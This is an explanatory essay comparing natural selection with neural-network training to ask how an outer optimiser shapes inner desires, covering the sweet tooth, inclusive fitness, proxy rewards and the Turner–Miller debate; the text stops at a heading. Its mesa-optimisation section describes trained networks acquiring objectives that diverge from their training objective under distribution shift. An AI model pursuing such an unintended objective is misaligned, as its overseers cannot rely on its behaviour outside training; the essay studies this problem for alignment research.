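# Selection pressure and desire: how far an outer optimiser can shape inner values

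## The three levels: selection, reward and desire

An outer optimiser is a process that changes or selects a system according to a measure of how well the system performs. For natural selection, the measure is reproduction, and for the algorithms that train neural networks, it is a number that engineers choose. Both processes act on a mind through what the mind does. Any desires the animal or network develops are a by-product, and they may or may not resemble the measure. Biologists first encountered this difference between measure and desire in arguments over how to explain animal behaviour. AI safety researchers took it up later, when they began to ask what a trained network might end up pursuing.

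The human taste for sugar is a convenient first case. *The Human Sweet Tooth* (Reed and McDaniel, 2006) gives the usual account of why selection favoured it. Sugar has calories, so a sweet taste marks food that an animal can use for energy, and sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous. They came mostly as fruit or honey. Honey was the only highly concentrated sweet food people had until quite recently, and they had to take it from bees. An ancestor who ate sweet things whenever she found them generally ate well.

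A child who reaches for a biscuit wants it because it will taste good. She isn't thinking about calories, let alone descendants. Even newborns' faces show contentment at a sweet taste.

Then sugar became cheap. People ate about 5 kg each per year in 1800, and the figure has since risen to 70 kg, according to *Sweet Taste Is Complex*. In Britain only 9% of children and 19% of adults keep to the recommended intake of free sugars (roughly, those that manufacturers and cooks add to food), as *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* reports. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* sets out the common explanation, mismatch, in which a preference that helped when sweet food was scarce is now triggered all the time and leads to obesity and diabetes. *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?* disputes the medical part of this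 explanation, arguing that past scarcity is not enough to explain unhealthy eating. The point about desire holds either way, because most people in rich countries still like sugar even though the old reason for liking it has gone.

### Selection and inclusive fitness

Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, a founding text of evolutionary psychology, describe natural selection as a feedback loop. Organisms make copies of themselves, with occasional random changes. Most changes that noticeably affect reproduction impair it, and a few improve it. A variant that improves reproduction becomes more common each generation until it has replaced the alternatives, while a variant that impairs it becomes rarer until it disappears. Changes with no noticeable effect become more or less common by chance. The loop has no foresight, and selection pressure is its systematic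 part, the steady tendency to keep some traits and remove others.

The measure in this loop is a little wider than an organism's own count of offspring, because relatives carry copies of the same genes. Inclusive fitness takes in both routes: an individual's effect on the spread of its genes through its own reproduction and through that of its kin. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the rule that follows. Selection favours a costly act of help when

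$$c < br$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper in offspring, $b$ is the gain to the recipient, and $r$ is their relatedness, one half for full siblings and one eighth for cousins. An animal that gives up one offspring so that its sister can raise three more comes out ahead, since half of three is 1.5. If it does the same for a cousin it comes out behind, at three eighths.

Biologists still disagree about how to define inclusive fitness. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) defends the standard definition, which counts the help an individual gives, against biologists who would also count the help it receives. Wild and West write that selection leads organisms to appear *as if* they were designed to maximise their fitness (their italics). That qualification matters for the study of desire, because Hamilton's rule doesn't address whether anything inside the organism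 represents fitness or aims at it.

### Two kinds of "why"

The biologist Ernst Mayr supplied the vocabulary for that separate question. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), he asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had begun its migration on the night of 25 August. He listed four causes, which he thought equally legitimate. The bird eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Unlike the screech owl nesting beside it, the warbler has inherited a constitution that responds to certain signals. The shortening days had made it ready to leave. And a cold air mass with northerly winds had come through that day.

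The proximate causes are day length and the cold front, which are acting on this bird's physiology now. The ultimate causes are the winter famine and the inherited constitution, which explain how warblers came to respond that way. Mayr thought that many heated quarrels in biology arose because one party gave a proximate cause and the other an ultimate one, and both treated them as rivals. He accepted that an individual bird can act purposefully, in the mechanical sense in which a programmed computer can, but denied that natural selection can, because it is a historical process with no goal. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* infers that we can explain the migration without supposing that the warbler has reproductive success as its goal.

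Two years later the ethologist Niko Tinbergen split each half again. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) arranges the result as a table of two proximate questions (how does the trait work, and how does it develop in an individual?) and two evolutionary ones (what is its history, and how did it affect fitness?). Desires belong on the proximate side. A proximate desire is what an individual wants and acts on, not the reason selection favoured wanting it. Tinbergen's question about development matters a good deal here, because the fact that sugar fed our ancestors explains why people have a sweet tooth but explains very little about how a particular person came to crave a particular brand of chocolate.

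### Organisms execute adaptations

Tooby and Cosmides argued that it is a mistake to treat everything a person does as an attempt to raise her fitness. "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers," they wrote. Over a very long time, selection built the mechanisms that now run behaviour, but it cannot adjust what an individual does in a particular situation.

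Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman, Susan, who salts her eggs. Someone who sees her as a fitness-maximiser will ask how the salt increases her fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would instead ask what mechanism, if any, produces a liking for salt, and how that mechanism fitted the body's need for salt and the supply of it in the Pleistocene. The liking may once have helped people reproduce but serve no purpose today. Where a mechanism does work by pursuing goals, they expect those goals to be things like staying warm or protecting one's infant. They add that a goal like "maximise your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. The argument about salt doesn't depend on this much stronger claim, and they name biologists who lean the other way on it.

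The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the idea to a different readership in his 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. He pointed out that a Phillips screwdriver will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, because its purpose existed only in the designer's mind. Taste buds don't contain their purpose either, and they had no designer. They come from a long line of ancestors who liked sugar, ate apples and had children. He thought a person who deliberately aimed to spread her genes would never eat a cookie unless she was starving.

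Yudkowsky goes on to trace a path from chocolate to weight gain to fewer dates to fewer children, but he gives no evidence for the later steps, which may be false. His point holds even if they are, because it rests on how human taste would respond to a change in sugar's effect on fitness. If taste tracked fitness, sweetness would lose its appeal wherever sugar became dangerous to the people eating it, and this hasn't happened.

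### From fitness to genome, from genome to desire

The taste bud is a sensor connected to circuitry that reinforces behaviour. It makes the eater want more of what she has just eaten but, as Yudkowsky also notes, it doesn't fetch any food. So there are at least three steps between selection and a desire.

1. Over generations, differences in inclusive fitness change which genes are common. The product is a genome.
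2. In each individual the genome directs the growth of a brain. That brain includes reward circuitry, meaning the inborn parts that produce pleasure, pain and other signals that steer learning, along with the rules by which it learns.
3. Reward circuitry and learning rules then meet a particular life. Out of the three together come particular desires.

For sugar, the genome carries two genes for sweet receptors, TAS1R2 and TAS1R3. The receptors send signals to the brain, where sweetness activates reward pathways. A child who has eaten a few biscuits learns that the tin on the shelf holds them.

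Mismatches can arise at two places in this chain. The first is between fitness and reward, because the reward circuitry responds to a proxy, something that accompanied fitness during selection but may not do so later. Selection seems to favour proxies partly because they are easy to detect. The tongue detects sweetness, but sweet things are not always nourishing or safe. Artificial sweeteners taste sweet but are not sugar. Ethylene glycol, used in antifreeze, is both sweet and poisonous, and Reed and McDaniel note that it accounts for a large proportion of accidental poisoning deaths in dogs. The dog's reward circuitry is working normally, but it evolved in environments without antifreeze.

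The difference between reward and desire is less familiar. Reward comes when sugar is already on the tongue, but a person can desire a bar of chocolate in the next room. No gene can contain a description of that bar, so the desire for it has to be learned. *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* distinguishes an innate preference for sweetness from a learned one that depends on exposure. It treats the idea that a steadily sweet diet produces a general desire for sweet things as only a hypothesis.

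The evidence on individual differences is consistent with this picture but doesn't prove it. Reed and McDaniel cite a finding that Iranian children in cities prefer much sweeter tea than children in the countryside, which looks like an effect of habit. But they also report that children with a greater genetic sensitivity to bitterness prefer sweeter drinks, so one can't attribute all the variation to experience. In human studies, a person's ability to detect faint sweetness doesn't predict how much they like strong sweetness.

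How much the genome leaves to experience varies. Mayr compared geese with cowbirds. A newly hatched goose takes the first moving thing it can follow as its parent. It inherits a disposition, a general tendency to react or learn in a certain way, and experience determines what it follows. A young cowbird grows up in the nest of another species, but once independent it seeks out other cowbirds without ever having seen one. It seems to inherit something close to a picture of its own species. So the second gap can be narrow, at least for some creatures and some wants.

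### Training and alignment

Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. In gradient descent, the standard method, an algorithm computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the measured error, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning, the network acts and receives a score for its actions, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

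Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask what such a process might produce inside the network. They distinguish what a system is optimised *for* from what it optimises, if it optimises anything. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in the bottle, but it doesn't pursue any objective. A trained network might be like the bottle cap, or it might itself search among possible plans for those that rate highly by an objective it represents internally. They call the second kind of network a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta") and its objective the mesa-objective. The training process is the base optimiser, and the measure it uses is the base objective.

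Hubinger and colleagues define outer alignment as closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended, and inner alignment as closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. Later authors use the second term more loosely. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) uses it for the question of whether a system robustly pursues the objective it was given. The looser sense is easier to apply because it lets one ask what a network pursues without first proving that it runs an internal search. Evolution had no programmers, so it poses no outer alignment problem, and the sweet tooth is purely a failure of inner alignment. However, Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an evocative analogy.

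They summarise the relation between the two objectives in a pair of equations:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\left(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ is its policy, the behaviour it produces. The equation on the right describes the network, which behaves in whatever way best serves its own objective. The one on the left describes training, which picks the parameters whose behaviour scores best on the base objective. $O_{\text{mesa}}$ affects that choice only through $\pi_\theta$. So two networks that have different objectives but behave identically throughout training get the same score, which gives no reason to prefer either one.

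Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which the agent earns a point for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that pursues doors and an agent that pursues red things will do equally well in training. If both are then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the first will go to the doors and the second to the red objects. This kind of change between the situations in training and those that come later is called a distribution shift.

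More varied mazes would solve that problem, but not every problem. Suppose a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else turns it on, and the score depends on the lamp. Because of the delay, the reward arrives with the light and not with the press, so the training data contain enough information to tell which one earns the score. But an agent that pursues light and an agent that pursues button-presses will both press the button as often as they can, and they will get the same score because training scores what they do.

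The equations also assume that a network serves its objective perfectly. If it doesn't, the range of possible wants widens. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It mistakenly believes that cleaning up dirt destroys it, so it cleans very well until it learns enough physics to correct that belief. Behaviour depends on both wants and beliefs, so a good score is evidence about the two together but can't establish either one alone.

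An optimiser that scores only a system's behaviour in a given set of situations can remove any want that, given the system's beliefs and abilities, leads to poor behaviour in those situations. It cannot select among the wants that remain, or guarantee that the system wants anything. Which of the remaining wants the system ends up with depends on where it started, which changes happened to be within reach, and what it was able to learn about. How much is left open depends on how varied the situations were and how strongly these other influences favour one want over the others.

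## Why selection favours desires for proxies over a desire for fitness

It seems odd that selection didn't produce animals that want to maximise their inclusive fitness. Selection favours whatever spreads genes, and an animal with that desire, if it was good at working out how to satisfy it, would eat, fight or help a cousin exactly when doing so helped spread its genes.

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows that if a person fully understood the causes and probabilities at work in her world, a desire to maximise her expected number of descendants would do strictly better than desires that also give weight to eating and sex. But nobody has that understanding, and without it, a liking for food can lead to more descendants than a desire for descendants alone.

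### What a lineage can find out and a person can't

Suppose a certain food raises a person's expected number of offspring from 2.00 to 2.02, perhaps because it has a vitamin that the local diet lacks. (The numbers are invented.) Family size varies a good deal for other reasons, so let its variance be 2. Someone who wants only offspring, and has no inborn liking for the food, has to find out whether eating it helps. The direct way is to compare people who eat it with people who don't. With $n$ people in each group, the standard error of the difference, roughly the size of the error that chance puts into the comparison, is

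$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}+\frac{2}{n}}=\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The true difference is 0.02, but the standard error doesn't shrink to that until $n$ reaches 10,000. Even then, the comparison will rank the two groups wrongly about one time in six. Halving the error takes 40,000 complete lifetimes in each group. No forager could observe that many lives, and she would know how many children she had in total only when it was too late to change her diet.

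Selection can favour eating the food without anyone counting offspring. Suppose some people like the food's taste, and each child inherits the liking, or its absence, from one parent. People with the liking leave 1% more offspring, so the ratio of likers to non-likers grows by about 1% a generation. The ratio doubles in 70 generations, and the liking goes from 1% of the population to half of it in about 460. This process is slow and not very reliable. A liking that first appears in a single person has only about a 2% chance of spreading, because a small family or an early death usually ends it. But the same mutation can occur again, and once the liking is common, chance is unlikely to remove it.

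Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, make the same point with a smaller example. Option A gives two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B has the odds reversed. A person who cares only about offspring, and doesn't know which option is better, tries each once and commits to the one that gave more, tossing a coin if they tie. Her chance of settling on A is

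$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{4}{9}=\frac{2}{3}$$

So a third of these experimenters commit to the worse option. People born with a preference for A always choose it and average 1.67 offspring, 7% more in every generation than the 1.56 that experimenters average once committed.

The example depends on A staying better. If the better option switched every generation, the experimenters would do better than people with a fixed preference for either one. Robson and Robalino therefore expect inborn desires for things whose value is stable and learning for things that change. In their model, a forager has to decide which foods to spend time on and where to look for each. Because game moves and fruit trees die, the forager does better with an inborn desire for the right balance of foods and the freedom to work out where they are each year. If the chance of finding each food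 in each place had stayed the same for long enough, selection could have fixed the whole routine, and the forager wouldn't need desires at all.

They compare this to the relation between a firm's owner and a manager who knows far more about its daily running. The comparison is only a metaphor, since no one is in the owner's position. The mathematics determines which desires would lead to the most offspring.

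In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) modelled a similar forager as a gambler facing slot machines with unknown odds. He found that individuals with the right utility function can adapt quickly to any such odds by following a simple rule of thumb, without any beliefs about probabilities. As Samuelson and Swinkels describe his model, attaching utility only to descendants gives the learner too small a sample. A learner who likes certain nutrients gets feedback from each day's meals.

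Samuelson and Swinkels think selection could shape desires for proxies far more easily than it could supply the knowledge people would need to act on a desire for offspring. Some people like carrots a little more than others do, and selection can act on that difference however complicated the route from carrots to healthy children. A brain with built-in knowledge of vitamin A, its effects on the body and how those affect reproduction would need many mutations that fit together. They argue similarly that small mutations can strengthen a sexual urge, but that it is much harder to evolve the knowledge that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a birth, and of how that chance varies with age and health.

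### How strong a liking should be

Samuelson and Swinkels use a simple model to show that the strength of an inborn liking does not reflect how much the thing liked contributes to fitness.

A person faces one choice, say whether to eat something. If she eats, she survives long enough to reproduce with probability $p$, and if she declines, with probability $q$. She gets a noisy signal about each probability and uses the same rule to turn both signals into estimates. Let $\delta$ be her estimate of $p-q$. Surviving to reproduce is worth 1 to her, and she may also get some extra amount $y$ from the act of eating. She therefore eats whenever $y+\delta>0$. The value of $y$ that does most for her fitness satisfies

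$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,p-q \mid \delta=-y\,\right]=0$$

The condition $\delta=-y$ holds when she is indifferent between eating and not eating. The equation requires that on those occasions eating makes no difference, on average, to her chance of reproducing. If it would help, a slightly stronger liking would raise her fitness, and if it would hurt, a slightly weaker one would. Her other choices don't matter, because a small change in the liking wouldn't alter them. The value of $y$ should be zero only if she is right, on average, when she estimates that the two options are equally good.

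In one of their examples, $q$ is always 1/3, but her signal about it is worthless and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. She sees $p$ exactly, and it too is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If she takes both signals at face value, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,p-q \mid \delta=t\,\right]=\frac{1}{6}+\frac{t}{2}$$

and the best liking is $y=1/3$. It is possible to work out what the liking is worth. Without it she reproduces 50% of the time. With it she reproduces 52.5% of the time, and if she simply knew $q$ the figure would be 55.6%. So the liking makes up a little under half of what her ignorance costs. It is a blunt correction, because it also makes her eat on some occasions when she shouldn't.

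On this account, an inborn liking for an action compensates for people's mistakes about what the action leads to. If people already know what it leads to, and want that, they don't need to like the action itself, however important it is. In Samuelson and Swinkels's example, someone who likes sex and knows what leads to it doesn't also need a taste for courtship.

Samuelson and Swinkels apply the same reasoning to fear. In their example, crossing a swamp full of poisonous snakes carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and otherwise has no noticeable effect. A poisonous mushroom kills 2 in every 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest very sick. The mushroom is more dangerous per encounter, but someone who wrongly thinks it is safe will nearly always find out and stop eating it, while someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe will keep crossing until a snake bites her. A fear that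 survives reassurance is therefore more useful against snakes. Samuelson and Swinkels offer this as a reason many people fear even harmless snakes and few fear mushrooms. The explanation fits, but they built the example around a pattern they already knew, so it can't count as a test.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a preliminary draft, ask how inherited and personal information should combine. Suppose that the right amount of some activity is $\sigma$, and that fitness falls with the square of the distance between $\sigma$ and the amount a person chooses, $x$. The experience of her ancestors points to an amount $s$, and her own observations point to $t$. Neither is exactly right, and the best choice is a weighted average,

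$$x=\lambda s+(1-\lambda)t$$

where $\lambda$ is the precision of the ancestral information as a share of the total. She sees $t$ and has no access to $s$. Rayo and Robson show that she will nevertheless make the best choice if her utility is

$$U=-(x-\sigma)^2-\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,(x-s)^2$$

The first term in the agent's utility function is fitness, and the second is a pull towards what worked for her ancestors. The pull has to be one of her desires because she can't know what worked for them. If the ancestral information is three times as precise as her own, $\lambda$ is 3/4 and the pull has three times the weight of fitness. The paper also proves that, under fairly general assumptions, a utility function that depends only on offspring is almost never the best one.

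Their illustration is a hike across Baffin Island. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, even though rivers are more dangerous overall because there are so many to cross. Ancestral experience gives clear guidance about large animals with fangs, and a hiker seldom has a good reason to approach one. But she often has a good reason to cross a river, and she can best judge whether to cross by looking at the current herself.

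Both models keep a desire for reproduction. The person in Samuelson and Swinkels's model gets a unit of utility from success, and fitness is the first term in Rayo and Robson's formula. So the models explain why people would want food as well as offspring, but they are much worse at explaining why people seem to care so little about fitness itself. Rayo and Robson's formula does bear on this, since the fitness term matters less as $\lambda$ rises and has no weight when personal observation is worthless. Rayo and Robson also point out that offspring depend on the person's action and the state of the world, so the same utility function can be rewritten without mentioning offspring. The first term is therefore no evidence that people must have a desire for offspring.

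Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, take goals such as health, wealth and sex as given and examine how happiness should respond to these proxies. They assume that a brain can produce only so much happiness, and that a person can't tell two options apart if she expects nearly the same happiness from them. Under those limits, the best arrangement is a step, with full happiness above some threshold and none below it, since spreading happiness evenly over every possible outcome would be wasteful. The threshold should move with what the person can currently achieve.

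In a model where happiness jumps from low to high at a single threshold, that threshold should be near 5 kg if a good day's gathering yields about 5 kg of fruit. In a richer forest where 8 kg is normal, 5 kg will disappoint the gatherer, although it is just as nourishing. Real happiness surely doesn't depend on a single threshold, but the model gives a reason why people get used to good fortune. It also implies that even a well-chosen proxy will produce a feeling that tracks recent expectations more closely than it tracks fitness.

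### The best reward for a limited learner

The people in these models already know how to act on their desires, whereas an animal has to learn. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, ask what an animal's reward circuitry should reward, given how the animal learns. They call the answer the optimal reward, and define it as

$$r^*=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\left[F(h)\right]$$

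To evaluate a candidate reward $r$, we place a learner in an environment $E$ drawn from the range it might face. The learner spends its whole life learning to obtain as much $r$ as it can, producing a life history $h$ with fitness $F(h)$. We repeat this many times and average the fitness. The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest average.

The learner searches for behaviour that earns reward, and has no access to fitness, $F$. This search runs inside an outer one, which compares reward functions only by the fitness that results. One candidate is the fitness-based reward, which gives reward when, and only when, fitness increases. The optimal reward must therefore produce at least as much fitness as this candidate. How much more it produces is a question for experiment.

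In the first experiment, the learner lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers, with a box in two of the four corners. After opening a box, the learner had one time step to eat the food inside before it escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness was the number of times the learner ate. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the learner was hungry and whether each box was open, half-open or closed. In one condition, closed boxes always held food, and the learner lived for 10,000 steps. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half.

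The best reward function gave the highest reward for eating, but it also rewarded the moment when a box was half-open. This led the learner to open the boxes again and again, even while they were empty. By the time food appeared, it had learned the way to both boxes, and it ran back and forth between them. A learner with the best fitness-based reward mostly stood near one box and waited for it to close. Some other reward functions made the learner open boxes even more often, but it then didn't take the time to eat.

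The second experiment gave a much larger difference. A simulated bird lived on nine squares arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the bird could see it only when standing on it. After the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird learned a model of its world and planned with it, but the model could use only the bird's current observation, with no record of where it had just been. Singh and colleagues let the reward combine eating with doing something the bird hadn't done recently in the same spot. They averaged the results over 200 simulated lives of 10,000 steps each.

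| What the bird was rewarded for | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only (the fitness-based reward) | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| The best mixture found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that wanted only worms ate about one in its whole life, far fewer than a bird that wanted nothing. Once it found a worm, its faulty model kept predicting worms in the same place, and in most runs it got stuck. The bird with the best reward had the same faulty model, but it also had a strong desire to do things it hadn't done lately. This desire took it around the corridors repeatedly, and it came across a worm about every 24 steps.

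Singh and colleagues got these numbers by searching through a list of rewards instead of simulating evolution, and they put novelty on the list because they expected it to help. They also gave the bird a kind of model that was bound to fail in this world. As they say of the boxes, a learner with enough time, a stable world and an adequate way of representing it could learn to maximise fitness from a simple fitness-based reward. The optimal reward therefore depends on the learner's weaknesses as well as on the world, which agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote. A desire that suits one kind of mind may suit another kind poorly in the same surroundings.

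Animals do seem to have desires of this sort. Singh and colleagues review old experiments in which hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and would cross an electrified grid to do it. Monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. An inborn reward for exploration explains the evidence better than psychologists' earlier view that animals learned to enjoy exploring because it had led to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned any such connection. A learned reward also normally fades if the thing it predicts stops coming, while the appeal of exploring doesn't.

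### Was a desire for fitness within reach?

Even if a desire for fitness would have helped, selection may not have been able to produce one.

Hubinger and colleagues argue from description length, the length of the shortest instructions that specify a thing. A genome can specify a desire for food or an aversion to pain quite briefly, because tastes and injuries produce signals in the body, and the instructions only need to refer to those signals. Early humans could not have inferred from what they saw, heard or felt that DNA exists, or how their actions affected its spread. A genome that made them care about inclusive fitness would therefore have had to include a model of DNA and of the many things that influence fitness. That model would have required long instructions, and incomplete versions of it would probably have been useless.

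The argument is convincing for inclusive fitness in its exact sense, but much less so for a rough substitute, such as a desire for many surviving descendants. That desire doesn't require any notion of DNA, and an animal that had it would behave in most situations as if it cared about fitness.

A related argument starts from variation. Selection can only act on differences between individuals. If none of our ancestors had the concept of inclusive fitness, then none of them could want it more than another did, and selection had nothing to work with. The equation that animal breeders use to predict their results makes this precise:

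$$R=h^2 S$$

$S$ is the difference between the average value of a trait among individuals that become parents and its average in the whole population. $h^2$, the heritability, is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences that parents reliably pass on. $R$ is how much the average changes in the next generation. Suppose people average 50 on a scale of how much they like sweetness, and parents, weighted by their number of children, average 55. If the heritability is 0.4, the next generation will average 52.

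Suppose an elder in some ancient tribe decides that people should have as many descendants as possible, and persuades a third of the tribe. The converts have more children, so the parents of the next generation score 5 points higher than average on wanting descendants. If the converts differ from the others only because they happened to be listening, $h^2$ is zero, and so is $R$. Their children will be back at the old average unless someone persuades them too. Parents might well teach their children the idea, but the equation doesn't cover cultural inheritance. In a tribe where nobody ever has the idea, there is no variation, so $S$ is also zero.

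The equation covers one generation and the variation that exists in it. Heritability can be zero today and positive later, once a mutation has introduced a difference, so a lack of variation at one time doesn't show that a trait could never evolve. The argument from variation therefore depends on the further claim that no mutation could have made anyone want fitness, because nobody had the concept of it. That claim seems right for inclusive fitness.

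### The trouble with grandchildren

Our ancestors did have concepts close to that of genetic fitness. They knew what children and grandchildren were and could count them, and a person's number of surviving grandchildren is a far better guide to her genetic success than how sweet her food is. If the lack of a concept of fitness had been the only obstacle, selection should have made the desire for grandchildren the dominant human motive, with comfort, status and curiosity kept only as far as they served it.

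Selection did not give humans an overriding desire for grandchildren. Many people are glad to have them, and selection may well be part of the reason. But probably very few would find a hundred grandchildren fifty times as appealing as two, and most people on most days make no decisions for the sake of grandchildren. This is casual observation, and nobody knows what people wanted 50,000 years ago. Even so, it is hard to believe that a desire strong enough to rule our ancestors' lives would now be so weak.

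Selection could have favoured a desire for grandchildren only if people used it in making plans at least occasionally and carried those plans out. The plans would also have had to produce more grandchildren than the tastes and habits they replaced, and people would have had to differ genetically in how strong the desire was. People without the concept of a grandchild couldn't have used the desire in their plans. But people had the concept, so one of the other conditions must have failed.

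A desire for grandchildren would not help a woman choose what to eat, because she could not detect a food's effect by counting them. Suppose a food raises her expected number of children from 2.00 to 2.02, with a variance of 2, and each child has two children on average, with the same variance. The food then raises her expected number of grandchildren from 4.00 to 4.04. This effect is twice as large as the effect on children, but the variance is 12 instead of 2. She would need about 15,000 lifetimes with the food and 15,000 without it before the standard error was as small as the effect, and she would have to wait a generation longer for the result than if she counted children.

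She could have reasoned about what leads to grandchildren instead of counting, and some of that reasoning would have been sound, for instance that a starving child will not live to have children. But parents already loved their children and fed them, so in such cases the extra desire would have changed little. Where it did change something, it would often have put a person's own theory about what leads to grandchildren in conflict with a taste shaped by thousands of generations of selection. Rayo and Robson's formula gives the desire for offspring little weight when the person's own evidence is much poorer than the ancestral evidence, as it would be in these cases. On this reading, we should expect something like a mild fondness for grandchildren.

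Other explanations are possible. Planning takes time and attention, and a forager may have had more urgent uses for both. Hunger and the love of comfort are much older than human foresight, and selection tends to adjust what is already there. There may also have been no available mutation that would have strengthened this desire, because genes can specify only so much in a brain that learns most of its concepts. Nobody has evidence about how ancestral plans for grandchildren turned out, so we cannot yet say how much each of these factors contributed.

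The case of grandchildren shows that having a concept of something close to fitness wasn't enough to make people want it most. It can't show what would happen in a population that fully understood inclusive fitness, because too little time has passed. Biologists have understood the basic rules of heredity since about 1900, and Hamilton published his rule in 1964. If a gene for caring about fitness had appeared in a few people in 1900 and given them a 1% advantage in each of the five generations since, the ratio of carriers to everyone else would have risen by about 5%.

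## How a genome can influence what a learning brain comes to want

A gene that made people want grandchildren would have to connect the neurons that are active when someone thinks about grandchildren to the brain's reward circuitry. But each person has to learn what a grandchild is, and the neurons that come to represent the idea in one person's brain are probably not the ones that represent it in another's. It is therefore hard to see how a gene they both carry could make the right connection in both.

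In 2022 the AI-safety researcher Alex Turner turned this difficulty into a general argument about where human values come from. His main example was the fear of death.

### Concepts have no fixed address

People build up their world model, their concepts and expectations about the world, over a lifetime. Before a child learns about death, it isn't settled which of her neurons will represent it. Genes can only build circuits out of parts whose position or type is predictable while the brain is growing. Turner inferred that genes can't build a circuit that is active exactly when a person is thinking about death. Evolution therefore can't have made us afraid of death by connecting such a circuit to fear. He thought the same was true of thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner, or someone else's higher status.

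By contrast, the cells that carry signals out of the eye grow in much the same place in everyone, so genes could build a circuit that responds to the visual pattern of a cute face and releases reward. Turner concluded that genes mostly supply fairly simple machinery, such as reward signals, the layout of the regions that learn, and how fast each region learns, and that values develop from this machinery over a person's life.

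He came to the question from an engineering problem. Suppose engineers want an AI that values trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree, but nobody can write a program before training that will find the concept inside the network afterwards. Turner argued that at least one of three things must be true:

1. There is a general way to locate learned concepts, and evolution produced it.
2. Evolution produced a way that engineers can't copy.
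3. Genes can't directly reach most of the concepts that matter to people.

Turner thinks that genes can't directly specify the values a brain learns. He thinks this would be good news for engineers, because it would mean that people come to care about each other without genes specifying that concern directly, and perhaps an AI could learn to care without direct specification too.

One possible reply is that concepts form in similar places in everyone. The neurons that detect edges are in the same part of the cortex in nearly all of us, and perhaps the concept of a person reliably forms at a certain distance from them. Turner answered that the cortex of people blind from birth divides up its work very differently, so their concept of a person should form somewhere else. A circuit connected to the usual place would miss it, and blind people would lack whatever concern for others that circuit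 provides. Since blind people do care about others, either the circuit isn't an important cause of caring or it doesn't exist.

This is a good argument against a circuit that depends on position. As Turner acknowledged, it doesn't rule out a circuit that picks out the concept in some other way. He put the chance that evolution had produced one for thoughts about other people at under 4%. After talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he put the broader claim that genes can reach several interesting kinds of thought at about 8%. He later lowered this to 3%, citing a dispute from the 1950s. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had treated the pecking of newly hatched chicks as innate, and his critic Daniel Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. That seems a weak reason to change the estimate, because showing that a seemingly innate behaviour has a history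 of development has little bearing on which concepts genes can reach.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022), in *The heritability of human values*, objected that the same argument would imply that genes can't build a spine or a retina, since they don't inspect those when finished either. Genetic variants spread when they happen to build a slightly better retina, and he argued that the same should go for variants that build a better fear. He also pointed out that nobody can follow the thousands of interactions by which genes build a finger, so our failure to imagine how they would build a fear of death is no evidence that they can't.

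Miller is right that selection can favour people who avoid dying, and Turner agreed, but they disagree about what that selection changes in a growing brain. Babies are born with a blink reflex, which suggests that genes can build the whole circuit with little help from experience. They are not born fearing death in the abstract or wanting banknotes. Unlike a finger, which is also complicated, such a fear or desire has to connect to a concept that each person learns for herself and that forms in a slightly different place in each brain.

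Miller's better evidence is that animals in many species respond appropriately to predators, mates, offspring and kin. He argued that we wouldn't see this if development were a serious obstacle. Turner replied with a hypothetical frog species whose adults learn to recognise a dangerous undercurrent that has no distinctive look, sound or feel. Selection might be unable to attach fear to it, and frogs would go on drowning. A biologist would see the dangers that the frogs avoid and would probably never notice the missing fear. So a long list of successes doesn't show how many useful fears or desires selection was unable to produce.

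### How much a genome can hold

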